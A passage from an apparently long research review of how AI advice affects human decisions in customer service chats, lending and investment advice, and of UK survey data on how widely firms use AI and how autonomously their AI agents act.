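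The division is valid only if access to the assistant has no effect on agents who don't use its suggestions. Ni and colleagues checked this among agents who had access but never used a suggestion. These agents became no faster, which supports the speed estimates. But their ratings rose by 0.039 points relative to the control group, almost as much as the average rise for everyone with access. That rise could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10), but it leaves some doubt about whether using the suggestions raised ratings.

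About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change this rate. The estimate rules out an effect of access much larger than half a percentage point in either direction. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant helped agents find and explain remedies but did not give them any new ones to offer. If so, a better language model would not reduce repeat contacts much unless Alibaba changed what agents are allowed to do.

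When agents used the assistant, customers also wrote shorter messages, sent more brief replies such as "okay", and uploaded about 11% fewer pictures. Agents may have understood the problem sooner and needed less evidence, or they may have settled on a diagnosis too early. Customers did not come back more often, so any early diagnoses can't have done much harm on average.

### Why the best agents did worse

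Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the agents who then received the assistant.

| Fifth | Chats with a suggestion used | Rating before | Rating during | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Third | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
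| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Among the top fifth of agents, repeat contacts within three days also rose, by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent an estimated 27% more time away from each chat while they dealt with other customers, although the evidence for this is weak. They also took 9% longer to respond, mostly late in a chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

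The researchers found little support for other explanations. Top agents received a similar mix of problems to other agents, and the suggestions matched their own final diagnosis about as often. Top agents with the assistant did not handle more chats at once than those without it. Over-reliance also seems unlikely, because top agents used fewer suggestions than most of their colleagues.

But much of the pattern could be *regression to the mean*. Customers rate only about 15% of chats, so an agent's earlier average is based on about 37 ratings, and luck alone can easily move it by 0.3 points. Some agents were in the top fifth because of a lucky month, and their ratings would have fallen the next month even without AI. Ratings for unlucky agents in the bottom fifth would have risen.

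Comparing top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't would remove this effect. Ni and colleagues describe their analysis as this kind of comparison, but the regressions they list adjust only for each agent's average, the calendar day, and recent workload and customer mix, not for how control agents in the same fifth changed. The estimated effect in the lowest fifth (+0.81) is almost exactly the raw change in those agents' ratings (+0.80), so the analysis subtracted almost nothing for any natural rebound. Time away from chats could have drifted in the same way, because it is linked to low ratings.

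The average effects don't have this problem, since they come from comparing two whole groups formed at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slightly lower quality among the best agents, which lends some support to the Alibaba result. They found no strong sign of regression to the mean, but they checked for it in problems resolved per hour, not in quality. It is therefore reasonable to expect the best agents to gain least from this kind of assistant, but less certain that it makes them worse.

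### Speed, ratings and repeat contacts as signs of a right decision

A customer of the software company might complain that they can't track an employee's hours on business trips. The premium version includes this feature, so the agent has to find the fault, but a customer with the standard version needs to upgrade. An agent who tells a premium customer to upgrade has made the wrong decision, but the chat will be short. If the customer believes the agent, they may also give the chat a good rating and not contact support again.

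Ratings can mislead in the other direction too. A customer will be pleased with a refund that the rules don't allow, but may respond to a correct refusal with a rating of 1 and an angry second chat. Repeat contacts are the best of the three measures because they depend at least partly on whether the problem went away. But they don't capture mistakes at the company's expense, mistakes that nobody notices, or cases where the customer gives up.

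*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) reports an experiment at another company, using data from December 2020 to November 2021. The company gave its agents AI-suggested replies starting on randomly varied dates. According to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the study by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 138 agents replied 22% faster and their messages became more empathetic and informative. Customers' messages became more positive. The study's appendix shows that customer sentiment clearly improved for agents with less than about six months' experience. The improvement for other agents was smaller and could be due to chance.

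The suggestions worked well when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because they helped agents find out why and offer an alternative. They barely improved the mood of customers complaining again about the same problem, such as repeated delivery failures, which no reply could fix. When a chatbot had already failed to help, very fast replies from a human agent made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood.

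A company could measure accuracy directly by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's reply, then comparing their decisions with the agent's. The closest measure in the Alibaba data is whether the problem type in the AI's suggestion matched the type the agent recorded at the end. Agents in the lowest fifth used the suggestion in 40.4% of chats where the types matched and 37.0% where they didn't. For the top fifth, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%.

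Those gaps are small, which suggests that agents were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. But some of the "mismatches" were harmless, such as a suggestion to ask "How may I help you?" later in a case. The agent's record may also be wrong or repeat the AI's diagnosis.

### Pay, monitoring and chat load

An agent who stops to check a suggestion loses time immediately, while a wrong reply may never be noticed. How much this matters to agents depends on how they are paid. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, usually based on targets for chats per hour and resolution rates. Taobao paid workers a rate per chat multiplied by a quality coefficient (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Both schemes reward quality, but only as far as the company can measure it.

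Monitoring can add to the pressure for speed. Managers at the software company met each agent weekly but could review only a few of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that managers often just told agents to improve a poor score, such as a long handling time. Managers also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents reach them. Agents may then use the time an assistant saves to handle more chats rather than to handle each one more carefully.

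Evidence is mixed on whether Taobao agents rely more on the assistant when they are busy. In an anonymous survey of 834 agents five months after the experiment, 67% said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, and only 9% when their workload was light. Agents typically had two or three chats open at once, and the experiment's records show that they used suggestions slightly less often when they had more open. Agents answering the survey may have been thinking of long queues rather than simultaneous chats, or they may not know their own habits.

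None of these experiments varied pay, monitoring or workload, so they can't show how much each affects reliance. Agents' other duties may also matter. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study at a meal delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels, apparently because work without AI now seemed worse by comparison.

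### When the AI answers the customer

A company can have AI do more than suggest replies. The Mack Institute's *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* lists six ways to divide the work, ranging from a person replying and a chatbot checking the replies later to a chatbot replying and a person checking later. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an arrangement between these two, in which an AI system held whole conversations with customers while a worker supervised.

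Wang and colleagues studied 647 workers and randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI system that answered customer chats. The system handled only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and the same workers handled the rest themselves. A worker could take over at any time, and software also flagged chats that were going badly. The worker remained responsible for completing the chat but no longer approved each message before the customer saw it. The company can also be responsible for such messages. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot.

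With the supervised AI, chats became shorter and the share of customers who came back within a week changed little, but ratings of the chats that the AI could handle fell substantially. The copilot had raised ratings without reducing repeat contacts. In both cases, ratings seem to have depended more on how the conversation felt than on whether it solved the problem. Alibaba had given the copilot to all its agents in February 2024, so this experiment probably compared the supervised AI with agents who already had the copilot.

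When the software called in a supervising worker because the problem was beyond the AI, the worker usually maintained service quality. When it did so because the customer was already frustrated, ratings suffered and workers put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, often earlier, they limited the damage.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential, but the evidence is indirect. The study did not randomize when workers took over chats, and a chat with an angry customer would be difficult for anyone. Alibaba's pay scheme may also have weakened workers' motivation. The company paid for these chats by volume whether the AI or the worker resolved them, and the paper mentions the quality coefficient only for chats outside the AI's scope. But pay can't explain why workers tried harder with technical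 failures than with angry customers, because it was the same for both.

The system also helped in chats that the AI did not handle. Supervising workers had fewer conversations to conduct themselves, so they switched away from these chats less often and gave them more attention. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality did not change materially. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

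The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises executives not to replace human agents entirely because, it says, assisting them gives better results than automation alone. Zhang and Narayandas's experiment compared agents with and without AI suggestions but had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't establish that claim. The Alibaba trial comes closer to testing it, but used a 2024 system on a narrow set of problems, with a person always available to take over. A 2026 model could probably handle many more of Taobao's chats, and might upset fewer customers before a worker stepped in.

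## Field experiments and company records in finance

A lender eventually learns whether its decision was right, which a customer service company rarely does. The borrower repays or defaults, so researchers can measure in money what a person adds to AI advice. But lenders see repayment or default only on the loans they make, which limits nearly every study of loan officers and AI.

### The lending decision and its two errors

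A credit model uses facts that fit in a database, such as income, debts and past repayments. It has learned from earlier loans which combinations of these facts tended to come before a default. A loan officer can read the same file and also talk to the applicant. The officer may learn that a sudden rise in debt paid for a house renovation that is now finished, or that the applicant's son is willing to help with repayments. Lenders cite this soft information as a reason for keeping officers.

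A lender can err by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose a loan earns the lender 1,000 yuan if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender should then lend only when the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 86%. If a loan officer overrides six AI refusals and five of the borrowers repay, the officer has made four more correct decisions than the AI but has lost the lender 1,000 yuan (5 × 1,000 − 6,000). Lending researchers therefore often measure profit rather than accuracy.

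Bank records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the software about 200 applicants, lending to 100 it would refuse and refusing 100 it would approve. The bank finds out only whether the first 100 repay, so it can count the officer's bad loans but not the good borrowers the officer turned away. An overcautious officer can therefore look excellent, because turning away doubtful applicants usually lowers the default rate. The missing outcomes also affect the software, which is trained on loans the bank made and so has the least data on the kinds of people the bank has usually refused.

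Researchers can partly address this problem. They can randomly assign applications to people or software, so that both assess the same mix of applicants. They can study credit lines that lenders increase or reduce rather than refuse. Or they can ask people to assess old loans with known outcomes, although a lender had already approved those borrowers.

### A slider for adjusting the machine's advice

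*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later for goods and makes the supplier a lender. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, an American company that pools their payment records. Its neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study one by one.

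At the end of November 2018, Credit2B randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers and gave them a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit line. The other suppliers saw the recommendation as before. They could still choose a different credit line, but many faced internal limits or needed a manager's approval. The experiment therefore compared decisions made with more and less discretion, rather than human decisions with a machine's.

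After the slider was introduced, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among the suppliers who had it than in the control group. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Still, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved relative to those of the control group's customers.

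The improvement came entirely from customers the model had little information about, namely private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. Suppliers learn about such firms through orders and conversations. For other customers, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was already making good use of those customers' public information.

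Where suppliers competed strongly for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but also to more sales orders. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, in which case a study that measured only late payments would wrongly count those overrides as mistakes. The model was trained only to predict whether a customer would pay on time, while the supplier also cared about sales.

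The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider's release, which is too soon to see many serious losses. Emails and a webinar also encouraged suppliers to use what they knew about their customers, so the results reflect that encouragement as well as the slider itself. Costello, one of the researchers, sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### When it helps to show the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examines how loan evaluators decide when to override an algorithm. Each evaluator judged an application alone, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' initial judgments and the algorithm's recommendations, a complementarity that laboratory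 experiments seldom find.

In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview published by Arizona State University's ASU News, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that evaluators were usually right to follow it. The gain came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to override it, though they did not do so much more often. Their most useful clue was what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the algorithm's reasons don't fit its recommendation. For example, if the software recommends refusing a loan but lists a steady job and low debts as the main factors, a loan officer can see that something is wrong without being a better forecaster than the software.

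These overrides reduced the number of good borrowers refused without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. In terms of the accuracy identity, evaluators corrected more wrong advice while still following nearly all the right advice. Some disagreements arose only because evaluators judged cases differently from the algorithm. These did not improve decisions, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

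*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that showing evaluators the machine's explanations increased the value of collaboration when they had plenty of information and reduced it when they had limited information. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators with both extensive information and explanations achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone, but those with only one of the two did not improve on the machine. Evaluators could have lowered the default rate just by refusing more applicants, but Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions and smaller gender gaps.

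The researchers found that evaluators connected new facts with others they had overlooked. People need other facts to check the claim an explanation makes. This may be why extra information helped here but not in the house-price simulation, where readers took every fact at face value.

Applicants can now use AI too, which may make some soft information less useful. In another experiment in Lu's summary, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers with no rise in defaults. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications were so alike in style that evaluators could learn little about the applicants from the writing, and they then put in less effort and made worse decisions.

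### A lender that went back to human officers

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations. A new 24% cap on the company's interest rates meant the AI could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards businesses for which soft information probably matters more.

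The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company randomly assigns the application to an officer, who typically meets online for half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer then decides and records the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

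| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates than the AI advised. In 61% of these loans, they had overridden an AI refusal. The share of all AI refusals that officers overrode is unknown, because Chinese privacy law led the company to keep no information about rejected applications. According to the company, officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved.

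Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 0.21 percentage points more, as a share of the amount lent, than the AI's would have. The median difference was 0.18 points. Officers lowered the profit on about 43% of loans, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points and a long tail of large losses.

The AI's profit has to be an estimate, because nobody knows what each borrower would have done on the AI's terms. An example in the paper shows how much depends on the assumptions. The AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender earned 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the credit line the borrower would have drawn half as much, which gives the AI a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is then

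(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = +2.4%.

But the borrower drew no more than the AI would have allowed. If the borrower had drawn the same 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the AI's profit would have been twice as large, or 6,982 yuan. The officer's contribution would then be

(5,933 − 6,982) / 100,000 = −1.0%.

Chen and colleagues consider their assumption more realistic because borrowers with larger credit lines draw more. This may be partly because officers give larger lines to people who want more money.

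Other assumptions could bias the result in either direction. One is that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates, which favours the AI because a competitor might have offered them a better deal. Another is that when the AI advised refusal, the company would have lent the money elsewhere at its average rate. The estimate still uses the actual borrower's repayment record in these cases, so it leaves out the benefit of avoiding a bad borrower, which favours the officers. This second bias may be small, because the company nearly always recovered the principal, even though borrowers fell more than ten days behind on about 16% of the loans.

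The records don't show whether the company earned more by giving officers the final say than it would have by following the AI, because an average gain of 0.2 points is too small to be conclusive when the assumptions are this uncertain.

### What made officers' decisions better or worse

Chen and colleagues also examined when officers contributed more or less than usual. This comparison is more informative than the overall average because a mistake in estimating the AI's profit matters less if it affects all loans similarly. The table shows the difference in officers' contribution between loans with and without each characteristic, in percentage points of the amount lent. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

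| Characteristic of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flows | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
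| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| Application came from a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
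| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | (0.00) | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |

The first five rows are the researchers' measures of soft information, and officers contributed more on each. The differences are modest, though, and officers may write more about borrowers they already have good reason to trust.

To measure soft information, the researchers had research assistants sort 2,000 of the comments by topic, then trained BERT, a language model, to sort the rest. So once an officer has written down that a borrower's daughters will support the business, a model can read it. The officer's advantage may lie in obtaining such facts rather than in making the decision. The lender could give the officers' notes to the AI and test whether its recommendations improve. A 2026 language model might also be able to conduct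 part of the interview.

Personal ties were associated with worse decisions. Officers contributed about one percentage point less on loans to borrowers from their home province, even though the shared background could have helped them learn more about the borrower. This suggests favouritism. Applications from remote areas were also a problem. Officers are supposed to visit the employees who collect applications and check that they don't misrepresent borrowers, but they probably visit distant provinces less often.

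Officers were also under pressure to meet targets. The number of loans they approved was an important measure of their performance, and a large screen in the company's meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time. Officers who were behind the usual pace contributed 0.7 points less. An officer who needs more approvals has a motive to override a refusal even when the AI is right.

Officers did worst, relative to the AI, with borrowers who had loans from other lenders. These cases require weighing several debts against each other, which software does well, and the officers' screens marked them. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. One officer told them that, with more than ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model". But whether a borrower has other loans doesn't measure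 the officer's attitude, so officers may simply be bad at judging complicated debts.

The evidence on fatigue is also indirect. Officers contributed less at the busiest hours and around holidays, when they were probably tired or distracted. A 2019 study of stock analysts, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that forecasts became less accurate as the day's workload built up.

The evidence that bad incentives make overrides worse is stronger than the evidence that soft information makes them better. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whenever the AI's credit line was large enough. The results for personal ties, remote areas, approval targets and other loans all held. Only two of the five soft-information results held, one of them weakly, and neither fatigue result did.

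### Paying officers for the quality of their loans

Before 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it assessed officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved over the previous 12 months. As the last two columns of the table show, mentions of family support and business prospects in the officers' comments were associated with larger gains after the change than before. The losses linked to shared home provinces and remote areas shrank and were no longer distinguishable from zero.

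But officers also lost more on borrowers who had other loans, in cases where documents had been requested, and on decisions made during busy hours. Those who fell behind their colleagues did more damage than before, since the number of approvals still counted for half of their assessment. Officers who now had more to lose from a default seem to have relied more on their own judgment, both where it was good and where it was bad.

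The company changed the scheme for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. The researchers left out loans not yet due, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year.

An employer can also try to strengthen officers' sense of responsibility without changing their pay. Lu's summary describes a microlending experiment in which evaluators received a prompt that presented them, not the AI, as the main authority. They processed the information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible. Their decisions were no worse, and the work did not feel harder.

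Lu's summary also describes an experiment at a Chinese environmental technology company. When the company's buyers saw an AI's recommendations, they relied on them too much and put in less effort, and purchasing costs rose. When only the managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder, partly because they knew someone could check their proposals against the AI's. A bank could similarly have officers assess an application before a manager compares their view with the software's, though it would lose any benefit of officers checking the AI's reasons.

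### People against full automation

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human underwriters, who decide on loans and set their terms, with a fully automated system. A lender had randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to one or the other. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Random assignment gave both the same mix of applicants, but profit per loan doesn't count the profit each lost by refusing good borrowers.

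According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky or complex ones. The gap also widened where underwriters had more reason to act against the lender's interests. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters were tempted to set interest rates too low to win business from competing lenders. They also describe a 2022 study by Liu, in which a model outperformed officers at a Chinese small-business lender. The officers used fewer facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

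The people in these comparisons had no AI advice, so the results show that software can outperform an unaided officer, but not how it compares with an advised one. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's study, the evaluators had AI advice and outperformed the algorithm.

Costello and colleagues found that people helped with borrowers who are hard to assess, while Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst with complex loans. Both can be true because the difficulties differ. A complex loan involves more data than a person can easily combine, whereas an opaque firm has too little data for the model, and someone who deals with the firm may know more. The officers in Zhejiang also fit this pattern, since they did worst with borrowers who had several debts and better when they had learned something in conversation.

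A bank that automates only some decisions should send its officers the applications that lack important data an officer could find. If it sends them every risky application, they will get many that software handles better. The software's confidence may not distinguish the two kinds of application, because it can be low for both.

Lenders still differ greatly in how much they automate, as Khoei notes in a study of why some hold back. One possible reason is that loan officers can adapt to sudden change. A model trained on ordinary years may misjudge borrowers in a pandemic, whereas an officer can take into account that a restaurant has just had to close. Average profits in normal times don't measure this benefit.

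### Analysts as a source of information for AI

Stock analysts forecast companies' results for investors. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst, compared it with human analysts, and then gave it the human forecasts as an additional input. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the study, the human forecasts were most valuable for companies with rarely traded shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a high risk of financial distress. These companies' published figures leave out much of what matters.

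Here the person supplies information and the model makes the final forecast, which reverses the usual roles. The model can learn from past results how much weight to give each human forecast, which avoids the double-counting that hurt the radiologists. This approach suits analysts' forecasts because regular earnings reports show how accurate they were. Lenders get this feedback much more slowly, and only on the loans they make.

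Some research firms already combine people and software to make investment recommendations. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli of "robo-analysts", computer programs that work with some human help. The programs' recommendations were less biased than those of human analysts, changed more often and had long-term value for investors.

### A banker's name on AI investment advice

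In investment advice, a person's involvement also affects whether the customer follows the recommendation. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this in 2021 with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used old loans with known outcomes and trained a neural network to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. The network's predictions were right 73% of the time.

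Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings, and then made final recommendations. They moved towards the AI's view, but in 30% of cases they still disagreed with its advice on whether to invest. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, although with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The bankers also could not add soft information, because they saw the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers.

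The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again, with a chance of being paid according to the result. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. The AI's advice and the bankers' were each right for seven of the ten loans.

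Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. For the four loans on which the banker with the AI and the AI alone gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and was not statistically significant for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker's presence rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

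Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in an online experiment. All 87 participants received identical advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. Involving a banker again increased the share who followed the advice, by about seven percentage points after statistical adjustment. Expectations of better advice did not explain the increase, since participants had estimated, on average, that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement was associated with more emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable relying on the adviser, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. The researchers did not vary trust directly, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

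### What the banker's involvement means for accountability

In the savings-bank experiment, the banker's involvement benefited customers. The advice was usually right, so following it more often led to better investments. Yang and colleagues put the increase in final payoffs at 45%, but their calculation uses logarithms, which give great weight to results near zero. The average payoff in euros may therefore have risen by a much smaller percentage.

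The same reassurance would be harmful if the advice were bad. Suppose a banker's involvement makes customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. If 70% of the advice is right, then for every 100 recommendations, customers follow about 11 more right ones and 5 more wrong ones. If only 40% is right, they follow about 6 more right ones and 9 more wrong ones. Yang and colleagues also warn about misplaced trust.

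The experiment did not depend on anyone having checked the advice or being answerable for it, though customers might reasonably take a banker's name to mean both. Each banker judged ten loans, both before and after seeing the AI's ratings, and spent about a minute per loan. Customers heard that one banker had worked with the AI, but for each loan they received the bankers' most common recommendation. Possibly no single banker had given all ten recommendations and could explain them.

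The online participants were not significantly more likely to think the adviser shared responsibility for their decision when a banker was involved, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Customers can therefore find a banker's involvement reassuring without believing they have passed any responsibility to the banker. If the investment fails, they may have followed the advice because of a banker who did not improve it and is not accountable for it. Whether the bank is accountable depends on its contracts and on financial supervisors' rules.

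A bank could make the banker's involvement more meaningful by recording each banker's judgment before and after they see the AI's advice, and their reasons for any override. It could then compare both judgments with the outcomes and tell customers how often bankers improved on the AI's advice. The savings bank's experiment shows that this is feasible for loans already made, since the researchers recorded nearly all of this information for 27 bankers in two weeks.

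## Surveys and work records on how widely AI assists and how much people check

Estimates of the share of British firms that use AI range from a third to three-quarters, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. These surveys show little about how AI affects decisions. But software companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it, so researchers can see how checking changes as AI does more of the work.

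### How common AI assistance is

The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, compares its own figures with other surveys. The table also includes a government survey of 3,503 businesses, described in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) and summarised in Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026).

| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
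|---|---|---|
| UK firms with 10 or more employees | The business uses at least one AI technology | 35% |
| UK private firms with 5 or more employees | The business uses AI | 32% |
| Senior executives of UK firms | The firm uses at least one AI technology | 71% |
| UK workers | They use generative AI for their job | 36% |
| Working people in Great Britain | They use AI for work or education | 55% |

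All the figures date from 2026 or were published that year. According to the ONS, higher estimates for firms reflect leaders' broad view of whether a company uses any AI, while lower ones capture direct use by workers or particular departments. Staff may also use chatbots without telling their employer. The government's interviewers ask for the person in charge of technology, and DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the 2025 edition of the survey, acknowledges that this person may not know about such use.

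Only 10% of AI-using firms with 10 or more employees told the ONS that they used it extensively. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

AI use differs greatly between industries. In the ONS survey, 58% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 13% of construction firms. Software developers are among the heaviest users. Over 70% reported daily use in a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Industry figures are less informative about law, because official statistics group law firms with architects and engineers. The figures also don't show how many doctors or lawyers receive AI advice on a particular decision.

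### Who has the final say in finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, have asked firms more directly who decides. They published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also described what their AI agents do:

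| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

People may have less control than the 2% figure suggests. Nearly half the firms had agents that act within preset rules, and these may also act without anyone approving each step. The percentages count firms with at least one agent of a given kind, so they don't show what share of decisions people make.

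The regulators' 2024 survey counted individual uses of AI instead. The Stack reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, so people made all the decisions in the other 45%. About a quarter of the uses with automated decision-making were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. But the survey counts a fraud filter that screens a million payments as one use, the same as a tool that helps one analyst write reports.

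Firms are most cautious with decisions that move money or directly affect customers. In the 2026 survey, 16% used agents to communicate with customers automatically, but no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on Financial Times reporting. The survey answers cover only agents, but a lender can also automate loan approvals with an ordinary scoring model, as the car lender in *Rise of the Machines* did years ago.

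None of these figures measure whether people judge the advice for themselves or just approve it. A bank could learn more from its record of overrides, but the override rate alone could still be misleading. If the AI is right 99% of the time, an ideal officer overrides 1% of its advice. An officer who overrides 1% at random has the same rate, but nearly all of those overrides are mistakes. To tell the two officers apart, the bank has to know which advice was wrong.

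Firms also know little about some of the systems that advise their staff. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the 2026 survey consider most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety.

### What bankers expect, and what worries them

FT Longitude, a research business owned by the Financial Times group, worked with the software companies SAS and Microsoft to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. Only 18% said their bank had fully working procedures for governing AI, and 42% had no defined way to shut down a model that crossed preset limits. If a model they could not explain performed better than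 one they could explain, 63% would accept it.

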